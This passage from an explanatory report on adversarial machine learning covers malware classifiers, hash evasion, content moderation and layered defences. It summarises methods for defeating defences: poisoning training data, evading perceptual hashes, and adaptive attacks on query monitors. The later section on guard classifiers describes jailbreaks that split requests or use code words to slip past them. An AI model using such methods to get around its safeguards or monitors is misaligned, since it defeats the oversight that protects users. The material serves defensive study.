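Altered malicious files easily evade a standard classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) presents two collections totalling 77,943 such files. A standard classifier missed 98.35 per cent of the files in the larger collection and 92.20 per cent of those in the smaller one.

Early attempts to train more robust malware classifiers produced too many false alarms to be usable. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes one that raised the false alarm rate to as much as 85 per cent for PDF files, and another that raised it to 67 per cent for Android apps. Antivirus companies usually need a far lower rate, since even 0.1 per cent produces 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless files scanned.

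Lucas, Pai and colleagues did much better in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). They trained a classifier that works directly on a program's bytes, using altered programs that were supposed to run exactly as before. The main obstacle was computing time. With the existing attack software, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years for one of the attacks. They reduced the time to between one and ten days by limiting the number of attack steps, making the software faster and sharing the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers.

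They measured the results at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, with an attacker who knew everything about the model.

| | Ordinary classifier | Trained on one attack | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware detected | 96% | 90–95% | 91% |
| Success of attack that moves code | 90% | 9% | 14% |
| Success of attack that rewrites instructions | 26% | 7% | 13% |
| Success of attack that adds unused bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

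For each attack, the entry in the middle column comes from a model trained on that attack. In the best configuration, the code-moving attack's success rate fell to 5 per cent. Training on random alterations was much less effective than training on calculated ones. Randomly moved code, for example, reduced that attack's success rate only from 90 to 78 per cent.

Training on all three attacks makes the classifier usefully more robust, but it then misses about 9 per cent of unaltered malware, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary classifier. Assuming every missed file does equal damage, the classifier trained on attacks is the better choice when more than about 7 per cent of malware uses the added-bytes attack, or when more than about 27 per cent uses the rewriting attack. An antivirus company could estimate these shares from the files it receives, although it would have to look for attacks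 that its current product misses.

The gains were smaller against attacks not used in training. When Lucas and colleagues tried a different set of alterations, the robust classifier caught 49 per cent of the altered files, while the ordinary one caught 23 per cent. They measured attack success on only 100 malicious programs, all of them 32-bit Windows programs that they could disassemble.

It isn't clear whether the altered files used in training have to work. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found that gradient-based training, which ignores whether a real file could match the altered data, gave little protection against attackers who used working files. Training on working files made the detector fully robust within the limits of the test. But *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes a method that doesn't need working files. On average, it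 produced detectors that were 54 per cent more robust and 7 per cent more accurate on ordinary files than those from earlier work, with 91 per cent less computation. The two papers tested different kinds of detector, which may explain the disagreement. If the second result holds for commercial detectors, the computation needed for training will be a much weaker reason to do without a robust classifier.

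### Detectors that go out of date

Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to any particular classifier. Malware writers add functions, adopt new tools and write new programs, so a detector trained on last year's files gradually gets worse. *TESSERACT* (2018) calls this time decay and argues that many studies had hidden it. Researchers commonly split files at random into training and test sets, so the detector could learn from malware that appeared after the files it had to classify. A company can't train on next year's malware, so these tests made detectors look better than they would be in use. Test results can also mislead if the harmless files come from a different period than the malicious ones, because a detector may learn to tell old software from new.

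*LAMDA* (2025) measured decay in four common types of Android malware detector, using apps from 2016 to 2025 that were kept out of training. Their F1 scores declined, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, while the rate of false alarms remained low and stable, so the detectors were evidently missing more malware. An owner who watched only for complaints about false alarms would not notice the decline. The size of the decline depends on the data, however, and the same types of detector declined only modestly on another collection of apps.

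A robustness score cannot show how much a detector will decay as malware changes, because a laboratory can test the detector on altered versions of existing malware but not on malware that nobody has written yet. Robust training may help slightly with decay as well. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that training on altered malware made detectors less accurate at first, but mildly improved how well most of them held up as malware changed.

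Companies usually counter decay by retraining the detector on recent files, which gives attackers another opportunity. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as harmless to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5 per cent of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent. The signatures that Raff and colleagues recommend for training data would reveal a label changed after the company collected the file, but not one that was already wrong. A company that retrains often therefore has to check where its new files come from and who labelled them harmless.

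## Evidence from content moderation

A malware researcher can run a program to see whether it does harm. A platform that removes abusive posts often has no such test, because people disagree about what counts as abuse. Large platforms combine several methods to decide which posts and accounts break their rules:

- Matching compares each upload with a database of material that people have already judged.
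- Learned classifiers score new material, for example for nudity or violence.
- Account signals, such as how many friend requests somebody sends, help to find fake and hijacked accounts, much as a mail service uses a sender's record.
- Limits on spread restrict who may broadcast live, what appears in search results, or how often an account may post.
- Human reviewers judge doubtful cases, and users can report posts or appeal against decisions.

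### Matching copies of known images

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string of bits that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash produces similar strings for similar pictures. Platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of child sexual abuse images and terrorist videos.

In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that would check photos on users' own devices before they were uploaded to iCloud. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A neural network reduces the picture to 128 numbers that describe its features. The program then tests which side of 96 fixed boundaries those numbers fall on and records each result as a 0 or a 1.

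Suppose a platform treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 10 of their 96 bits. The first two rows of this table use averages that Struppek and colleagues measured on 1.28 million pictures. The last row assumes that the bits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance.

| Compared with the original | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture, moderately compressed | about 2 | Match |
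| The same picture, mirrored | about 28 | No match |
| An unrelated picture | about 48 | No match |

The platform can deal with mirroring by adding the mirrored picture's hash to its database, but it can't list every possible edit in advance. It could instead raise the limit to 28 bits. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, about 1 in 37,000 pairs of unrelated pictures would then match, so with 100,000 pictures in the database, a typical innocent photo would match two or three of them.

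### Tests of perceptual hashes

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them white-box access. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 test pictures with barely visible alterations, and still succeeded every time when they required half the bits to change. They also made about 90 per cent of the pictures match an entry in a stand-in database of dog photos. An attacker who did this with a real database could flood the reviewers with false alarms or incriminate someone by sending them an innocent-looking picture.

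Attacks can also succeed without white-box access. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five other perceptual hashes with an attack that needed only the hash of each image it tried. It avoided a match for more than 99.9 per cent of images while preserving their content. The alterations varied so much that adding altered copies to the database would probably not have helped. Matching thresholds loose enough to make the attack harder would probably have flagged more than a billion images a day.

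Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argued that earlier tests allowed attackers too many queries and too much distortion. They limited both, with at most about 5,000 queries for each of 100 pictures, and concluded that the hashes were notably robust. Their figures support this for Meta's PDQ, which their best attack evaded 1 per cent of the time. But their best attacks evaded NeuralHash 28 per cent of the time and Microsoft's PhotoDNA 92 per cent. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits. A platform that required a closer match could miss some of the pictures they counted as failed attacks.

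They proposed flipping a tenth of the hash's bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from queries. The highest attack success rate against PhotoDNA fell from 92 to 27 per cent. However, on a 96-bit hash the noise would change about 10 bits, the whole allowance in the example above, so copies that nobody had altered to evade detection would start to escape it too.

These results depend heavily on where the platform runs the check. If the program is on a phone, an attacker can reverse-engineer it, as happened with Cylance's antivirus model. If it is on the company's server, an uploader usually learns only whether the platform blocked the picture, which is less than even Madden and colleagues assumed an attacker could learn. But a server can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so companies and governments became interested in checking on the device. Apple dropped its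 plan in 2022, after criticism mostly about privacy.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Rosen gives the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no one reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

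Facebook's classifiers missed the broadcast because the company had few similar videos to train them on. Rosen adds that a more sensitive classifier might flag thousands of video-game streams, and reviewers could then miss a real attack among them.

Once Facebook had the video, it could look for copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed about 300,000 that had already appeared. Matching at upload therefore stopped about 80 per cent of the copies Facebook found that day. Neither count includes copies Facebook missed, and *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found some still on the site a year later.

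The copies that got through were often altered. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions and later raised the count to more than 900, as the journalist Oliver McAteer reported. Some users edited the video to defeat the matching software, but many others filmed a television or recorded their screens without trying to evade detection. A hash less sensitive to ordinary copying would have caught many of these recordings, even if a clever attacker could still have evaded it. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which was often intact when the picture had changed too much for the software to recognise.

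YouTube had the same trouble, and new copies arrived as often as once a second. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting* includes an interview with Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. Engineers had hashed the original video, but users uploaded tens of thousands of variations, including very short clips and animated versions. Normally YouTube's software flagged a video and a person decided whether to remove it. Mohan's team suspended the human review and let the software remove videos immediately, knowing that it would also remove harmless ones. They also turned off the option to search for recent uploads, which made new copies harder to find even if every model had missed them.

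Facebook changed its rules as well as its models. In *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*, Rosen (2019) announced that anyone who broke its most serious rules even once would lose access to live broadcasting for a set period, such as 30 days. In the same announcement, Facebook committed $7.5 million to university research on detecting altered media. Facebook rejected a broadcast delay because it carried millions of live videos a day and a delay would also have held up users' reports. Neither company said how much each measure achieved, so the case is better evidence of what failed than of what worked afterwards.

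### Altered images in illicit advertising

Advertisers of illegal products have a steady financial motive to get past filters, whereas the Christchurch uploaders had many motives. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for sexual pictures that carried advertisements and had been altered to evade filters. They found more than 4,000, of which 35.6 per cent got past all four of the widely used detectors they tried, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. They kept only pictures that had got past at least one detector, so the share among all altered pictures is probably lower.

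The alterations were easy to see, like those on the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. An advertiser doesn't mind if a picture looks odd, as long as customers still want to look at it and can find out how to contact the seller. Yuan and colleagues designed their software around those two needs. It first looked for text or a scannable code, then examined each person in the picture separately, because the advertiser had to leave something recognisable. In a test, 91 per cent of the pictures it flagged were of the kind it was meant to find, and it found 85 per cent of all such pictures.

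Many of the advertisers also used hijacked legitimate accounts, which made up 1,676 of the 3,552 accounts that spread these pictures. A platform that trusted accounts with a long and honest history would have trusted nearly half of the 3,552.

### Judging an account by its connections

Facebook removes most abusive accounts early. It removed 1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to the slides for *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a system for finding the ones that remain.

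An ordinary classifier uses data on what an account does, such as how many friend requests it sends, which an attacker can easily change. Deep Entity Classification also uses data on the account's friends, their connections, and the groups, devices and internet addresses associated with them. It calculates more than 20,000 features for each account.

Suppose a fake account sends 200 friend requests a week, and its 50 friends send an average of 10 each. The attacker can cut the account's requests to 20 whenever he likes. But if he controls five of the friends and stops them sending any, the friends' average falls only from 10 to 9. To lower it further, he has to control more of the friends or find different ones.

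Here the designers gain robustness by choosing inputs that an attacker can't easily change. The model may still be as sensitive to changes in its features as any other. In terms of robust accuracy, the designers have reduced $\Delta$, the set of changes available to the attacker, instead of training the model to withstand a larger set.

Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on more than 30 million accounts labelled abusive by automatic rules or user reports, and on a larger set presumed harmless. They then trained a second model on 240,000 accounts that people had checked. They tested the system on accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier defences. When set so that 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged were abusive, the system found half of the abusive accounts. A classifier that used only each account's own behaviour couldn't reach 95 per cent at any setting.

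In a month of normal use, an average of 3.8 per cent of Facebook accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2 per cent without the system, so it removed about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that the other defences had missed. Throughout the month, at least 97 per cent of the accounts it flagged were abusive. The researchers saw no sign of attackers adapting to it, although attackers had adapted to earlier detectors within hours.

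These are the company's own figures, and the test lasted only one month. The method was good, though, because people labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day. Attackers who had learned to evade the system would have shown up in that sample, provided the reviewers recognised them. The phishing study had no such sample.

An attacker could try to build a large network of fake accounts that befriend one another, or befriend an innocent user until he looks abusive by association. Xu and colleagues think both would be difficult. The system has less information about accounts with few connections, and it does not cover real people who break the rules from their own accounts. It can therefore help against organised fraud, but it does not determine whether an ordinary user's post is acceptable.

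### When people disagree about the right answer

Facebook banned every copy of the Christchurch video, even in a news report or a post condemning the attack, which let software remove copies without considering why somebody had shared them. The ban also removed posts by people who, Rosen says, wanted to denounce the violence. A platform can't ban insults this way, because the same words may be abuse from a stranger and a joke between friends.

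Robust accuracy is also harder to measure when careful reviewers disagree about a post, because the tester has no agreed label to use. It is unclear, too, which changes the test should permit, because the tester can't tell whether an altered post is still abusive without knowing what it means to its intended readers.

Coded language makes moderation harder. Some users write "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid filters, and Yuan and colleagues found sellers disguising their contact details with jargon, emojis and similar-sounding characters. A platform can add such terms to its filter, but people also use "unalive" to talk about grief or ask for help, and a filter that blocks every use of the word would remove their posts too.

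A group may also give an ordinary word a hateful second meaning. The right label for the text then changes, and even a model that resisted every possible alteration would get it wrong, because nobody has altered the text. The platform needs people who know how the group talks, and it has to update its rules or model as usage changes.

Stricter filters remove a lot of lawful speech because most posts are harmless. Suppose a platform receives 1 billion posts a day, of which 1 million break its rules. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag 900,000 abusive posts and about 5 million acceptable ones. Removing every flagged post would delete more than five acceptable posts for each abusive one.

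### What human reviewers can check

The platform could have people check each flagged post before deciding whether to remove it. At one minute per post, this would take about 12,300 people working eight hours a day. That number is plausible, since Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2019, but a minute is very little time for a contested judgement. If the reviewers were wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would remove about 250,000 acceptable posts a day instead of 5 million, and leave up 45,000 abusive posts that the classifier had flagged.

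Review is therefore very good at correcting false alarms but does much less about successful attacks. The classifier in this example misses 100,000 abusive posts a day, and no reviewer sees them unless somebody reports them, so an attacker who fools the classifier usually avoids the reviewer too. User reports can catch what the classifier misses, but nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast while it was live, and people who go looking for forbidden material have little reason to report it.

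Human review also fails when too much content arrives at once. Facebook's 15,000 reviewers would have needed more than three working days to watch 1.5 million copies of the 17-minute video in full. Hash matching avoids this by applying one person's judgement to every copy the software can recognise, so a better hash is valuable even to a company with thousands of reviewers.

The random checks in the Facebook study come closer to an outside check on the model, because the model doesn't choose which accounts people review. The company can use them to learn that attackers are getting through, but they don't stop an attack unless the attacker's account is in the sample.

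### Automated enforcement since 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, said that it had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. It kept automatic scanning for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, but for less serious violations it would wait for a user's report before acting. It later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta achieved this largely by limiting what its software decided. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent.

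YouTube has continued to defend automated enforcement under Mohan, now its chief executive. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports cases in which automated systems closed channels and human reviewers restored them hours or days later. These cases show that appeals can correct mistakes, but not how often mistakes happen or how many wrongly closed channels stay closed. Even a successful appeal may come too late to prevent a loss for someone who earns a living from a channel.

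Language models offer a different way to apply contested rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that read a platform's written policy and a post, then give a verdict with an explanation. If a word acquires a hateful meaning, the platform can add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate, and that the new models were too slow and expensive to run on all content.

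A moderator of this kind also reads text that attackers write, so it is exposed to prompt injection, as in the advertisements that Unit 42 found. How much an attacker gains depends on what the platform lets the model decide. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for a second opinion before removing some posts. If such a model can cancel a removal, an attacker who fools it can keep online a post that the first classifier caught, but if it can only flag additional posts, fooling it leaves the attacker no better off than if the platform had never added it.

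## Whether imperfect layers add up to a secure system

How much a second model adds to a platform's defences depends on whether it misses the same posts as the first.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a product has three layers of defence, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ stand for a miss by each layer, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

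Suppose a system has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks when used alone. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they all fail on the same inputs, every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, so the system misses 10 per cent of attacks, the same as with one layer.

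Even a small shared weakness can make layered defences much less effective. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.1 per cent. Now suppose each layer's miss rate is the same, but 2 per cent of attacks exploit a flaw that all three share, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Together they then miss about 2.1 per cent, roughly twenty times as many. An attacker who knows about the shared flaw will use it every time, so the layers will stop none of that attacker's attacks.

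Layers also stop some honest users by mistake. Suppose each layer stops 1 per cent of them. The table assumes that each layer makes both kinds of mistake, missing attacks and stopping honest users, independently of the other layers.

| When the product blocks | Attacks missed | Honest users stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Its only layer objects | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three layers objects | 0.1% | 3.0% |
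| At least two of three layers object | 2.8% | 0.03% |

An owner who can't accept stopping 3 per cent of honest users might therefore choose the third rule, even though it misses 28 times as many attacks as the second.

These are figures for a single attempt. An attacker who makes $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance in 100 attempts but only a 5 per cent chance in five attempts.

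Feedback can help an attacker even more than extra attempts. Against three independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, he needs about 1,000 attempts on average if he learns only that he failed. If he can see which layer stopped him, and can keep whatever got him past the earlier layers while he works on the next, he needs only about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. Spammers on Facebook get less of this help because they usually can't tell which layer caught them.

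### How visible an attacker's queries are

Limiting attempts helps an owner only if attackers need several. Evtimov and colleagues found that even fully informed attackers usually needed several attempts, but gave no success rate. Eykholt and colleagues counted the queries needed to fool two classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They ran each attack 100 times. The black-box Square attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the picture, needed 63 queries on average for the ordinary model and 72 for the adversarially trained one. A gradient-based attack needed about 7 for the ordinary model and 21 for the other.

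Most queries in an attack were nearly identical pictures. The model's owner can look for this repetition without judging whether any one picture is hostile, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. Eykholt and colleagues tried three simple detectors, each comparing new queries with the last 50. To succeed, an attacker had to fool the model before the detector raised an alarm. The table gives the number of attacks caught out of 100.

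| What the detector compares | Square attack, ordinary model | Square attack, robust model | Gradient attack, ordinary model | Gradient attack, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 66 | 76 | 65 | 94 |
| Hashes that are alike for similar pictures | 83 | 92 | 51 | 87 |
| Fingerprints of parts of the picture (Blacklight) | 76 | 87 | 59 | 93 |

Each detector caught more attacks when the model was robust, because the attacker had to send more queries, which gave the detector more to compare. This is good evidence that improving the model can improve a defence outside it. But the results for the gradient attack are less relevant to real products, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can test images on their own copy, where the owner's detector never sees them.

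An attacker can also hide hostile queries among innocent ones. When the gradient attack against the robust model included 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between hostile ones, its success rate against Blacklight rose from 7% to 25%. With longer gaps, the earlier hostile queries dropped out of the detector's memory and almost every attack succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time or money, and that an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory gets caught. They also note that stealthier attacks in earlier work still needed a few hundred queries that the target would flag as bad. Those queries should attract attention if the product's operators investigate flagged queries.

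These detectors would be useless if they constantly blocked honest users. Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. The landmark result is encouraging, since tourists take similar photographs of the same buildings. But real users also resend a file when an upload fails, or submit consecutive frames of a video, and a standard test collection may contain few such repeats. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attacks such detectors can catch, and shows that catching more tends to raise more false alarms.

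### Attackers who expect a detector

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed monitoring queries to detect attacks, but it also presented attacks meant to evade its detector by disguising the similarity between queries. Later detectors withstood such disguises. One of these, Blacklight, also kept a single record for all users, so an attacker gained nothing by spreading queries over several accounts. Its developers reported that every attack they tried failed.

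That success didn't last. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) attacked four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design, with methods that adapted to the detector's behaviour. The best attacks raised the success rate against each detector from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. At the prices online services charge, the extra queries cost between $1 and $18. Changing the detectors' settings didn't restore the protection.

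Each refusal helped the attacker learn which queries the detectors would flag as similar. Three of the four detectors only refused the suspicious query, so the attacker could continue from the same account. The 2019 design banned the account, which forced him to open others. The tests allowed up to 100,000 queries per attack, and the successful attacks used from under 200 to more than 30,000. A limit of 50 queries a day per customer would have slowed many of these attacks, provided that new accounts were expensive or hard to get.

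The results therefore show that similarity detectors can't protect a model when the attacker is free to keep trying. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Eykholt and colleagues tested a product that closes accounts and has staff to investigate alarms, so the results are weaker evidence about that kind of product.

### When one part weakens another

Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. That wasn't so in the product that Evtimov and colleagues examined, where one model's failure to stop an invalid input could disrupt the models after it, which engineers call a cascading failure. A hostile input could compromise the whole system this way. An input that was merely unusual could make later models and code behave unpredictably, which revealed information that helped an attacker find a hostile one.

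One component can also leak information that another needs kept secret. Eykholt and colleagues describe how Proofpoint, an email security company, included its model's outputs in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, collected the outputs and used them to train a copy of the model. They could then use the copy to design messages to evade the original. In another case they cite, a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, exposed private source code and security credentials that an attacker could have used to download information about its models.

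Query monitoring creates a privacy risk. If a detector compares each picture with everything other people have submitted, a refusal on a new account suggests somebody has already submitted a similar picture. Keeping separate records for each account would avoid this, but an attacker could then split his queries among several accounts.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers can get past a model and its guard together, so putting one model in front of another doesn't prevent both from failing at once.

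Some defences interfere with each other even when nobody is attacking. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, combined defences that protect a model against different risks, such as hostile inputs, leaks of training data and theft. They counted a pair as conflicting if it made at least one measure of performance noticeably worse. Of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier research, eight conflicted. Adversarial training, for example, tends to suppress a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets an owner prove a model is his. The order in which they applied the defences sometimes mattered too. They used one small network and one collection of photographs, and their defences work on the model rather than on the system around it, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often a spam filter and a sending limit would conflict. The results do show that an owner has to test the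 combination he intends to use.

### Dividing the work between model and system

Layers are more likely to complement each other if their designers decide in advance which attacks each should stop. *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, calls robust models "necessary but not sufficient" for a secure system. It proposes a model that stops one realistic type of attack and relies on existing system defences to stop others.

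*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that combines system controls with model training. The owner keeps the model's parameters secret, returns only a label rather than a confidence score, and limits and monitors queries. These controls do little against a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses a public model to craft an image and may need to submit only that one. PubDef trains the owner's model to resist these attacks and relies on the controls for other attacks.

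Unlike standard adversarial training, PubDef prepares its attacks in advance on a few public models, then trains the new model to label the resulting images correctly. For CIFAR-10, the team used four public models trained in different ways. It then tested the new model on images from all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported its accuracy under the most successful one. The new model had been trained on only four of these combinations, but its accuracy under the most successful of the 264 was just 1.7 percentage points lower than under the most successful of those four.

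Because the model has fewer attacks to resist, it loses less accuracy on unaltered inputs. On ImageNet, PubDef classified 78.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 80.4 per cent for an ordinary model and 63.0 per cent for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Under the worst transfer attack, PubDef classified 63.0 per cent correctly, compared with 36.2 per cent for the adversarially trained model and 0 per cent for the ordinary model.

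A white-box attack reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero, and PubDef does little better against an attacker who can send many queries. The team therefore combined it with an existing defence that adds random noise to every input, which makes the model's answers less informative to an attacker. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and during a Square attack of 1,000 queries.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
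|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, with noise | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 78.9% |

PubDef with noise did much better under attack than PubDef or the noise alone. But the noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 7 points, so the combination lost much of PubDef's advantage. It beat the adversarially trained model with noise by 4 points on unaltered pictures and by only 1 under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested the combination with a single attack method, following the noise defence's test procedure. After what happened to the query detectors, an owner would want to see it tested against an attack designed for it.

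The division of work depends on each part's assumptions. Sitawarin and colleagues admit that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute model and transfer attacks from it, as the researchers who studied Gmail's file-type model did. The owner also can't keep the parameters secret if the model runs on customers' devices, as Cylance's did. PubDef covers only small changes to pixels. The arrangement looks sensible for a public image service whose attackers have little money.

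### Anthropic's guard classifiers

A guard classifier is a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses guards to stop jailbreaks that would get its Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The request classifier was also meant to catch attempts to get round the answer classifier.

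In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported the company's own figures for the first version and a new one. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. The new version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

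The first version had failed partly because its two layers worked separately. An attacker could split a request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in code words that made sense only when read with the request. Each classifier then checked only half of a harmful conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, describes replacing the two with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. With this extra information, the single layer did better than the two separate ones.

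The team paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a subject. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 |
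| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic emphasises that the final version has the lowest rate, but testers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to rank it above the others. If it were only as good as the design in the third row, testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average. There is stronger evidence for reading both sides of the conversation together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in the three later designs in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the first design, although the team changed the questions, the payments and some of the guarded models between rounds.

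The number also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that made the third design answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic says that nobody testing the final version has found one.

Its first stage checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the second, which decides whether to refuse. An attack that either stage misses gets through, so the two stages are not defence in depth in the usual sense. If each stage missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, the pair would miss 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the second stage alone. The designers avoid this by making the first stage flag conversations readily. In the third design, it passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Since the first stage cost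 about a third as much to run as the second, the pair cost roughly 43 per cent as much as running the second stage on everything. The owner can spend the savings on a better second stage.

The final version does gain some security from combining different kinds of evidence. Its first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity instead of its words. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the language model tended to catch different attacks, so together they did better than either alone.

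Disguising a request to get past a guard may also worsen the answer the attacker receives. The team tried two of the disguises on a test of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. This difference suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### When layers add up

Suppose again that three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. An attacker sends a new variation each time and needs one success.

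| Conditions | Chance of success in 5 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently, and he learns only that he failed | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| All three share a flaw that 2% of attacks exploit | 10% | 87% |
| Layers fail independently, but he sees which one stopped him | 2.6% | 99.8% |
| All three fail on the same inputs | 41% | Almost 100% |

The most favourable row applies only if the layers fail for different reasons. A spam filter that reads words and a record of the sender's past behaviour nearly meet this condition, because rewording a message doesn't improve the record. Two neural networks trained on the same examples are much more likely to fail together. Separate copies of a safeguard can also depend on a common part, like the shared service that undermined OpenAI's isolation in July 2026.

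An owner can reduce feedback to attackers by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, or by delaying the response. But honest users can't correct a mistake or appeal against it unless they know what went wrong. A bank could explain a refused payment by telephone after checking the customer's identity, but a free service with millions of users can't do that for everyone.

A limit of five attempts per account works only if the owner responds to what the product detects. If the attacker can easily open new accounts, 20 of them give him 100 attempts. The owner has to make replacement accounts hard to get, investigate clusters of failures, and repair the flaw once somebody gets through, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same input. If a single success does irreversible harm, a response comes too late, and the layers have to stop the first attempt, even one that the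 attacker perfected on another model. They are least likely to do so when the product runs on the attacker's own computer, where he can test each layer separately for as long as he likes.

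## What laws and standards ask of models and of systems

A company choosing between a more robust model and better safeguards around it also has to consider the law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has some of the most specific rules on the subject. Its main security duty applies to AI systems, and a separate one applies to companies that supply the most capable models.

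### High-risk systems

Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*.

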